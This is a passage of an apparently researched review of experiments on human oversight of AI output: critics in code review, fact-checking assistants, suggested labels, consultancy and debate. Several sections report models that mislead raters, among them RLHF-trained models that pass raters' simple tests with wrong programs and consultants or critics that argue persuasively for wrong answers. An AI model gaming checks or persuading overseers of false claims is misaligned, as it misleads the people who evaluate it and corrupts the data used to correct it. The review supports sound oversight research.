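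The contrast comes partly from what the researchers measured. If Tufano and colleagues had counted only the issues in each final review, they would have reported a gain of about 50%. McAleese and colleagues judged assisted reviews mainly by other contractors' ratings.

Saunders and colleagues did find that critiques helped raters catch more planted errors in summaries, so the choice of measure cannot fully explain the different results. But their unaided raters worked quickly and missed most of these errors, while Tufano and colleagues' unaided developers took longer and found half of the planted issues, which left fewer for a critic to add.

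In 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited the experiment with GPT-4 as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much, but their own tests show AI reviewers improving rapidly, although on different bugs and programs. If today's reviewers are also better on programs like those Tufano and colleagues used, the ideal condition is now a better guide to what they can do than GPT-4's results. Results from that condition suggest that developers would find more issues but still save little time.

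### Showing the critique after a first pass

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they see an automated review. That should keep the automated review from influencing where they look first. The review could still help them find more issues, though the team does not expect it to save time. Their experiment did not test this order. The closest evidence comes from the puzzles in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, where people under time pressure over-relied on advice less when they gave a first answer before seeing it.

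*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two AI aids for developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar, a review shown at the start and an assistant they could question when they wanted. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. These preferences don't show which aid helped them find more bugs, and Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that preferences are a poor guide to this.

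In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) built prototypes meant to counter confirmation bias and decision fatigue in reviewers. They evaluated the prototypes with usability tests and questionnaires, and reviewers received some of the techniques well.

Spadini and colleagues considered hiding earlier comments until each reviewer had finished, as scientific journals do. They saw no need for this because they had found no strong negative effect from seeing the comments. They also expected that hiding them would make reviewers duplicate each other's work and learn less from one another. These drawbacks matter less for a rater who works alone and whose critic can produce comments at any time.

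A direct test would give three groups of reviewers the same total time. One group would see the critique from the start, another would see it halfway through, and the third would get no critique and use the second half to look again. The researchers would include some spurious flaws in the critique, and would count the planted flaws it omitted separately from those it listed. They could see whether an unaided first pass keeps reviewers searching for flaws on their own, and whether it makes them better at rejecting false comments.

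## Fact-checking and labelling experiments with an assistant that is sometimes wrong

Few of the code-review experiments measured how much harm a wrong comment does. Fact-checking suits this question better because most claims are either true or false, so researchers can count people's mistakes separately when the assistant is right and when it is wrong. In most of these experiments, the assistant gave its best answer, which was sometimes wrong, and nobody had told it to defend a wrong one.

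In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind explains that researchers need both counts because an assistant can raise people's average accuracy but, in the cases it gets wrong, leave them less accurate than they would be without it.

### A fact-checker for Gemini's answers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Each gold label was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking. The crowd workers had no such training, but they could search the web.

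The team also trained a version of Gemini to check facts in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for sources that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotes from the search results as evidence.
4. It explains, claim by claim, what the evidence implies.
5. It gives a verdict on the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

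The program ran this procedure 50 times for each sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33. It took the majority verdict as final and used the share of attempts that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. For instance, if 20 of 33 attempts end in "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

The AI was more accurate than the crowd workers. Its verdict matched the gold label for 87.7% of the sentences, while single workers averaged 75.1%. A majority vote among the five or six workers who rated each sentence reached 80.6%, although the appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same measure.

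### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The AI's advantage disappeared where its attempts disagreed with one another. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowd workers' majority vote. Jain and colleagues therefore tested a routing rule that keeps the AI's verdict when its confidence is above 0.62 and otherwise uses the human verdict. This raised accuracy over all the sentences to 89.3%.

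The gain is small because the rule changes few verdicts. It corrects a net 30 of the 1,918 sentences, reducing the number of mistakes from about 236 to about 205. About 111 of the AI's original mistakes were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 were among the 1,638 sentences that the rule never sends to a person, so even perfect human raters could not have raised overall accuracy above 93.5%.

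Most of the AI's attempts agreed on those 125 mistakes, so they are probably systematic errors, which a model in training can exploit.

The routing rule works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and the sentences it is unsure about are not equally hard for people. Both conditions held here. However, the team chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences it used to measure the result, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. Routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 0.74.

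### Ten conditions on the hardest sentences

The routing rule leaves people with the sentences on which the AI is least reliable. It was less accurate than they were on these, but its research might still have been useful to them. The team divided raters into ten separate groups, with about 72 people in each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work:

- one saw only the search queries and results,
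- one saw the search results and the quotes that the AI had selected as evidence,
- six saw various combinations of evidence with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and
- one saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

All nine assisted groups read warnings that the assistant could be wrong. When the screen showed a verdict, a note beside it repeated the warning.

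| Shown to raters | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | About 69% | 84% | About 45% |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

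These are averages for single raters, and the figures with "about" are estimates from the other published results. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were about 15 percentage points more accurate where it was right and about 16 points less accurate where it was wrong. The AI was right on only six in ten of these sentences, so the losses cancelled out most of the gains. Where the AI was wrong, a verdict with a confidence score but no reasons also made raters significantly less accurate, while the verdict alone had no statistically significant effect.

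Showing raters evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that made them more accurate where the AI was right and no less accurate where it was wrong. One likely reason is that these raters had to reach a verdict themselves. Another is that the AI can find good evidence and still reach a wrong conclusion. For example, it might find a reliable source for the depth of a lake but misread the sentence it is checking. A rater who sees only the quotation from the source can still use it, while one who sees the AI's reasoning also sees the misreading.

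The 64.0% therefore doesn't measure how well raters resist bad evidence. Jain and colleagues note that they sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, without checking whether the evidence was sound. *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking study, warns that cherry-picked quotations could be highly persuasive. It also gives some reason to think an AI's reasoning can be safe to show if it stays close to the sources, because people who saw explanations that quoted relevant evidence and related it to the AI's verdict did not rely on incorrect advice more than people who saw no explanation.

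Extra time alone is unlikely to explain why evidence helped. Every form of help made raters slower, and the experiment had no time-matched control, so time may have contributed to the gain. But raters who saw only search results took the longest and were hardly more accurate than those without help.

The benefit of showing raters evidence is less certain than the harm of showing them reasoning and verdicts. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons with the unaided group. The team also repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, worth an hour's pay, for raters who got at least 80% of their verdicts right. In the repeat, raters with evidence scored 72.4% and unaided raters 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

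The bonus seemed to encourage unaided raters to work carefully. On sentences where the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. But the bonus did not stop raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts from repeating the AI's mistakes.

The opposing reports caused no clear over-reliance, perhaps because raters ignored them. The reports were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the team had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

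### When raters gain practice

To find out what evidence adds to the routing rule, the team opened that condition to everyone who had taken part before. On the 280 uncertain sentences, single raters now scored 75.1% and a majority vote 84.5%. With these votes, the routing rule was 91.3% accurate over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% with the original unaided votes.

However, the unaided votes came from the first round, and many raters had practised since then. The team ran a further round with an average of 471 raters in each of four conditions. Unaided raters averaged 82.7% accuracy over all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the uncertain ones, up from 67.3%.

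| Human verdicts used for the uncertain sentences | Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| None (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| Unaided, first round | 89.3% |
| With evidence, after some practice | 91.3% |
| Unaided, final round | 90.3% |
| With evidence, final round | 90.5% |
| With evidence, reasoning and verdicts, final round | 89.3% |
| With evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, final round | 88.9% |

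Practice alone could account for at least half of the apparent gain from evidence, since unaided raters reached 90.3% in the final round. They cast fewer votes per sentence than in the first round, which probably lowered their score. Evidence made no significant difference in the final round.

Showing everything, including the confidence score, now lowered single raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Raters who saw all this material had scored about 69% in the earlier test, so their accuracy had barely changed, while unaided raters' accuracy had risen by almost seven percentage points. A skilled rater can lose more accuracy by following an assistant that is right only six times in ten.

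It is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning. Raters had gained experience from this project and from other teams' fact-checking tasks, but those who returned may also have been better from the start. Either way, a test on newcomers is a poor guide to what will help experienced raters. A company that relies on such an assistant would need to have some raters work without it and repeat the comparison as the others improve.

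### Explanations, source passages and arguments for both sides

Two years earlier, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had compared an AI's explanations with the sources behind them as aids to fact-checking. The researchers divided 80 crowd workers into five equal groups and gave each person 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that other crowd workers had written to fool people.

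One group saw only the claim, and another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third saw a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT had based on those paragraphs, and a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. A fifth group saw two arguments by ChatGPT, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. ChatGPT's verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims.

| Shown to people | Accuracy where the ordinary explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
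|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people got 74% of their verdicts right with explanations and 73% with paragraphs, compared with 59% with the claim alone. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed which ones needed more care.

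The choice between explanations and paragraphs depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right for a share q of the claims, people's expected accuracy is

with explanations: 0.87q + 0.35(1 − q)

with paragraphs: 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q).

The two are equal when q is about 0.70. ChatGPT, at 0.78, was slightly above that point, which fits the near tie in overall accuracy. DeepMind's AI was right on only 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, and raters did best on those when they saw evidence without a verdict. The people and tasks differed, so this threshold is only a rough guide. But it helps explain why an assistant's explanations can look useful on ordinary cases and fail on the difficult ones that a routing rule sends to people.

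The paragraphs might have helped more if people had read them in full. Ten of them totalled about 1,900 words, nearly eight minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. The workers evidently skimmed them, helped by highlighted keywords.

Adding the explanation to the paragraphs seems to have made people more likely to agree with ChatGPT's verdict, even though they had the sources. Where the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 43% with both and 54% with the paragraphs alone. Where it was right, accuracy was 87% with both and 79% with the paragraphs alone. With only 16 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant.

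Sources are not a fully independent check on an AI that relies on them too. For about a fifth of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed for a verdict. ChatGPT was right on 68% of these claims, compared with 80% of the rest, and people who saw the paragraphs were also less accurate on these claims. DeepMind's evidence could fail in the same way, since it came from the AI's own searches.

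Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to be misled when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but removed much of the benefit when that explanation was right. People had to decide which argument was better, and ChatGPT could invent support for a false claim. For example, Joe Torre ranked fifth in baseball history for wins as a manager, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim that he ranked third stated this as fact, and some people believed it.

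Some of the protection came from ChatGPT's failure to follow instructions. About 27% of the reasons people gave for their verdicts mentioned that both arguments supported the same answer. A model that could argue equally well for either side would not provide this clue.

People who had only the ordinary explanation also relied on clumsy errors to catch wrong verdicts. When they correctly rejected a wrong verdict, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labelled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. A reader can spot such a contradiction without knowing about Hughes, but a better model would make fewer of them.

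### Suggested labels that raise the model's own score

Raters often have to make judgments that no source can settle. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied such a task in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using an experiment with 410 crowd workers and preregistered main hypotheses. In the main part, workers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 in New York with themes such as "Basing decisions on data". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

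Some workers had no help. Others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text with a note that they came from an AI, or already highlighted in the form. The suggestions did not make the work faster, though the researchers had expected them to. Unaided workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79 seconds. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for the difference.

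Workers with suggestions were more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community's concerns better, but they did no better on simple questions that tested whether they understood the task. The majority chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed for an excerpt when workers had no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did. The note about AI made little difference.

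GPT-4's suggestions changed what a reader would conclude from the conversations. Unaided workers found only four excerpts in which people said they had based their health decisions on data, making it one of the rarest motives. Workers who saw the suggestions as plain text found 19, enough to make it fairly common.

The task has no objective answers, so these figures do not prove that the tags got worse. GPT-4 may have applied the definitions more carefully than tired crowd workers did. But GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the other model in the experiment, agreed more with each other than either did with unaided people. The two models may share an interpretation of the themes that differs from the human one, in which case the suggestions replaced one interpretation with another.

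The circularity is clearer when researchers use the assisted tags to score the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's tags that are correct with the share of correct tags that it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Scored against unaided people | Scored against people who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
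| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Each model's tags were the same in both columns, so a company that tested its model this way would record a large improvement even though the model had not improved.

Agreement among raters would not expose the assistant's influence on them. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's tags without help, and on 38% when the tags were already highlighted. A manager who treats agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the highlighted version, although some of the agreement comes from everyone having seen the same suggestions. If the tags were then used to train a reward model, it would learn some of the assistant's preferences as though they were human ones.

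Suggested labels can also do harm on tasks with a right answer. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, cites evidence that they can lower people's accuracy when the model is wrong. It suggests having a separate model pick out doubtful labels for people to redo, much like DeepMind's routing rule. DeepMind's results suggest also hiding the original label from those people.

### Noticing a wrong score and changing one's own

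A rater who follows a wrong suggestion may have missed the error, or may have had doubts and deferred to the assistant anyway. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy by the final verdict, so their results do not show which happened. *EduPanel* recorded raters' agreement with the AI separately from their final scores. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, before they saw any AI scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each aspect, rated their agreement with the AI from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

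The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with scores at least two points higher or lower. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. The analysis covers 26 of these errors, each seen by all 12 experts, and counts an error as caught if the expert's agreement rating was 1 or 2.

The experts caught 44% of the errors and gave equally low agreement to 10% of the correct AI scores. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% to 55%. The experts also caught a larger share of the errors where the AI praised a video too much (51%) than of those where it criticised one too harshly (40%), though the AI praised too much in only nine cases.

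Catching errors in the AI's scores had little effect on the experts' own scores. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The low revision rate can be appropriate, because an expert who has already given a video the right score should keep it after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The experts overlooked more than half of the planted errors but seldom followed them. Of the 312 ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, only about 11 moved towards the wrong score, which is 17% of those revised.

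The experts probably benefited from recording their own scores before they saw the AI's. DeepMind's raters saw the assistant's material from the start and were much easier to mislead, but they were crowd workers on a different task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deciding first.

Experts who rarely change their scores also keep some of their own mistakes. The narrator of a video on cell division said that DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, but it is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 experts initially accepted the narrator's claim as essentially correct, though one admitted not knowing enough to judge. The AI identified the mistake. To benefit, an expert would have had to believe the AI and lower a score they had already given, which takes more than recognising that an AI score is absurd.

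The experts made some use of the AI's correct scores. Where the researchers had planted no errors, the average distance between an expert's score and the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But no group rescored the videos without the AI, so a second look may have produced part of the gain. The person who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments. The gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' unaided scores.

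Asking these experts whether they agree with the assistant would record doubts that a final score alone leaves out. *EduPanel* proposes using disagreement to decide which cases need another review.

The experts' catch rates give a rough idea of what that would achieve. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong by two points or more. An expert who disputes 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones would dispute 44 wrong scores and 90 correct ones. A second reviewer would then have 134 cases to examine, about a third of them real errors. The other 56 wrong scores would not reach the second reviewer.

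## Assistants that argue for wrong answers and outputs trained to win approval

The assistants in the fact-checking experiments gave their best answers and misled people only by mistake. Raters can also encounter text that is persuasive whether or not it is true. The output they are rating can be like this, because training on human approval can favour errors that raters don't notice. A critique can be too, if the assistant was told to defend a wrong answer or was rewarded in training for convincing raters.

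### Wrong answers that pass more often after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge the same models' work before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python solution to a problem from APPS, a collection of difficult exercises that average 34 tests each.

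The team trained the reading model with two reward models, a task-specific one that imitated human verdicts on similar arguments and a general one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programs, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so it based the reward on how raters check programs. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

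The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

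| Before and after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after RLHF than before. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed does not explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, raters' hit rate fell from 59% to 35%, which is worse than chance.

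After RLHF, the model's errors were harder to see. Before, the model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters who could not follow the code relied on their tests. The raters had not become lazier. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

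In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier version passed 58.3%. Yet the worse program passed every test the rater wrote. Writing tests is a form of structured reflection, but here it falsely reassured the rater because training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests. A check that catches ordinary errors may therefore stop working once training has rewarded a model for passing it.

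The experiment can't show how much raters would have benefited from more time, because the team did not vary the time limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. At 240 words a minute, a rater could read about a fifth of a passage in three minutes. Pang and colleagues' readers, who had no time limit, agreed with the gold label on 91% of QuALITY questions, so a full reading would probably have prevented many of the mistakes. It is less clear how much another half hour would have helped the programmers. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and larger models might produce more correct answers, more convincing errors or both.

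### Stories cut short during training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on how ordinary this RLHF was. They inspected the team's code and found that the reading model had seen only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from these excerpts. The reward models did not see the story at all. This setup left the reading model little to learn except how to sound right, because it usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it.

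They then repeated the training with the general reward, using whole stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study.

The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that developers with limited computing power often cut texts short, and that it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article.

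Given the critique, it is much less likely that RLHF misleads people in this way whenever developers use it, but the critique does not change what the raters did when they saw the outputs. The result for programs is also more reliable, since the cuts affected only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect there. The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that a model trained against a check that can't recognise correct work can learn to pass the check, and that hurried people are then fooled too. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled raters far less often.

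### An assistant that defends an assigned answer

To study persuasive assistants, researchers often use a design called consultancy. A judge chooses between two answers, and a single assistant argues for the one the experimenter assigned it. The judge knows that the assigned answer is wrong half the time and can usually question the assistant. A consultant defends an answer while a critic lists flaws, but a rater who believes a wrong consultant makes the same kinds of mistake as one misled by a critic, accepting a bad answer and rejecting a good one.

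In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, to act as judges and consultants on questions about stories from QuALITY. Consultants could read the whole story, but judges saw only the consultant's arguments and short, software-verified quotations. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of all consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Verified quotations can't prevent this, because a consultant can mislead by leaving evidence out.

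When GPT-4 played the same role, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because it lied clumsily enough for them to notice. How well judges resist arguments for wrong answers depends on the model and the task. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the consultant and asked 68 people to judge claims about Covid-19. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each participant gave an initial verdict, exchanged messages with the consultant over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict.

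| Consultant's position | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, judge initially right | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Right, judge initially wrong | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| Wrong, judge initially right | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |
| Wrong, judge initially wrong | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |

When these rows are combined, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancel out, so average accuracy fell only slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

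All these judges had committed to an answer before the consultant said anything. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, answering first reduced over-reliance among people under time pressure. Here, about half the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after a wrong consultant argued against it. No group skipped the first answer, so it may still have helped, but it did not prevent over-reliance on an assistant that kept arguing.

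### What an opposing assistant adds

In a debate, two assistants defend different answers and each can attack the other's claims. The method rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who can't find the flaw in an argument can rely on the opponent to point it out.

The first tests found no benefit from assistants' arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions, with quotations from the text. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds with the full passage. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement. Changing the time limit to 60 or 120 seconds in pilot tests made almost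 no difference. The result resembles Jain and colleagues' finding that raters did best with evidence and no verdict.

The arguments in that experiment did not respond to one another, so largely the same team added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Sixteen judges, chosen for their good results in a pilot, had up to five minutes per verdict. They answered correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% of the time with only the passage and quotations. When the researchers gave them a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was significant.

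Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, and most of them favoured debate.

| Experiment | Who argued | Accuracy with one consultant | Accuracy with two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0% (61.4% before) | 70.1% (63.2% before) |
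| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% (51.3% before) | 57.6% (41.3% before) |

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the story from the judges, who chose the right answer 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. The team limited every transcript to 900 words, so the debates' advantage did not come from giving judges more to read. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy.

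In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about little-known technologies. Accuracy rose significantly with debate and did not rise with consultancy. But the two groups started at different levels. The published percentages also fit groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance.

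Parrish and colleagues' judges, unlike most of the others, could search the passage themselves. An opposing critic may likewise add little for a rater who has the sources and the skill to use them. In the experiments where debate helped, the judges lacked either the text or the background knowledge, so those results are a better guide to what happens when a rater has to judge work outside their own field.

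The comparison with consultancy also flatters debate as a model for rating. In a debate, someone always defends the right answer, whereas in half the consultancies nobody does. Most assistants are right much more than half the time. With Rahman and colleagues' figures, if a consultant is right in a share q of cases, the expected accuracy is

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q).

This equals the 70.1% that their judges reached with debate when q is about 0.70. A single assistant that is right more often than about 70% of the time would give better average results than the debates did, if people trusted it as much as they trusted the consultant. Debate could still be better for producing training data, because a model could learn to exploit verdicts that follow a single assistant's mistakes.

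An opponent helps only if it finds the flaw and the judge listens. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round, so judges who wanted a high place on the leaderboard had a reason to hurry. Requiring one more round would take little effort and give raters time where it is likely to matter.

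Using several judges may also help. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate verdicts of people who had read a debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before they read it. Discussion among judges added nothing to the gain from reading.

### Critics rewarded for convincing raters

A critic model can mislead raters without being instructed to. CriticGPT learned from a reward model that predicted how highly contractors would rank a critique. If contractors mistake certain false claims for true ones, the critic can earn more reward by making those claims more often. After enough training, it could become more convincing to raters without becoming more informative. Training a model for approval creates the same pressure on any kind of output.

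This argument requires that people sometimes reward false critiques, which seems safe to assume. McAleese and colleagues' contractors often disagreed about whether a flaw was spurious, and the consultancy experiments show how persuasive an assistant can be when it argues for a wrong answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether selecting for persuasiveness favours false claims over true ones. Khan and colleagues had a model write several versions of an argument and kept the version that another model rated most persuasive. Consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from this than those arguing for right ones, so judges became less accurate. In debates, the same selection made judges more accurate, because debaters arguing for the right answer gained more. But these judges were language models, and choosing among finished arguments pushes less strongly towards persuasiveness than training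 does.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a less worrying result for consultants that were actually trained to persuade a language-model judge. When each consultant spoke only once, the judge's verdicts were more accurate with more skilled consultants. They were more accurate still with models trained to win debates, even though neither side could respond to the other in this test. Learning to face an opponent seems to have produced arguments that helped the judge.

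Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Higher average accuracy therefore does not rule out misleading arguments.

None of these teams trained a critic to mislead raters and then measured the errors in their ratings. The consultancy results are the closest substitute, but those assistants were told to argue for one side. The results can't show how often a critic trained on contractors' rankings would start to make false claims, or how long raters would keep believing it.

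Planting errors is a partial defence. When trainers know about a real flaw, they can reward a critic for naming it, however polished the critique is. CriticGPT's training did this for much of its data. But knowing about one bug does not show whether the critic's other objections are true, so a critic could name the planted bug and also add plausible but false objections.

Planted errors may also differ from the errors that training on approval leaves behind. Detectors that use a model's internal activity had been nearly perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but when Wen and colleagues tested one on programs from a model after RLHF, it did little better than guessing. A critic might do better because it examines the program itself, but its score on planted bugs would not prove this.

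### Errors that the critic shares with the generator

An honest critic can still fail if it has the same gap in knowledge as the model that wrote the output. For example, a model may try to keep users inside "/safedir" by checking only the first characters of a path, which is not enough. A critic built from that model may approve the check because it has the same gap, and the rater may take the clean report as evidence that the code is safe.

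A critic can find flaws in another model's output even when both started from the same pretrained model, as CriticGPT did with ChatGPT's code. A model may have learned a fact but fail to use it when writing an answer, in which case reviewing the answer can help.

Repeated reviews miss many of the same errors, though. In Dong's tests, the catch rate rose from 10.7% with one reading to only 30% with eight. If every reading had the same independent chance of catching each fault, eight would have caught about 60%. Some faults were evidently much harder than others for that reviewer to catch, and rereading did little to expose them. Jain and colleagues' repeated fact-checks likewise agreed on many of the AI's mistakes.

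Training can make these shared errors a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose a hypothetical set of outputs contains 20 shared errors, of which the critic catches 10%, and 80 other errors, of which it catches 80%. It catches 66 of the 100 errors. If training on the assisted ratings removes three quarters of the other errors and none of the shared ones, 40 errors remain and the critic catches 18 of them. The outputs have improved, but the same critic now catches 45% of the errors instead of 66%. The percentage would fall in the same way whenever training first removes the errors that the critic catches more easily.

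Training the critic separately helps with incentives, because a critic rewarded for finding flaws gains nothing when the generator's work is approved. But separate training won't reliably supply facts that neither model learned, and a critic from another developer may share many of the same gaps. In Schroeder and colleagues' tagging task, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed more with each other than with unaided people. In Dong's tests, twenty readings by three families of models still missed more than half of the faulty functions.

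Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis suggested that people can fill some of these gaps when they know things the models don't. A company could use this by having some raters judge without seeing a critique and checking which errors only those raters catch.

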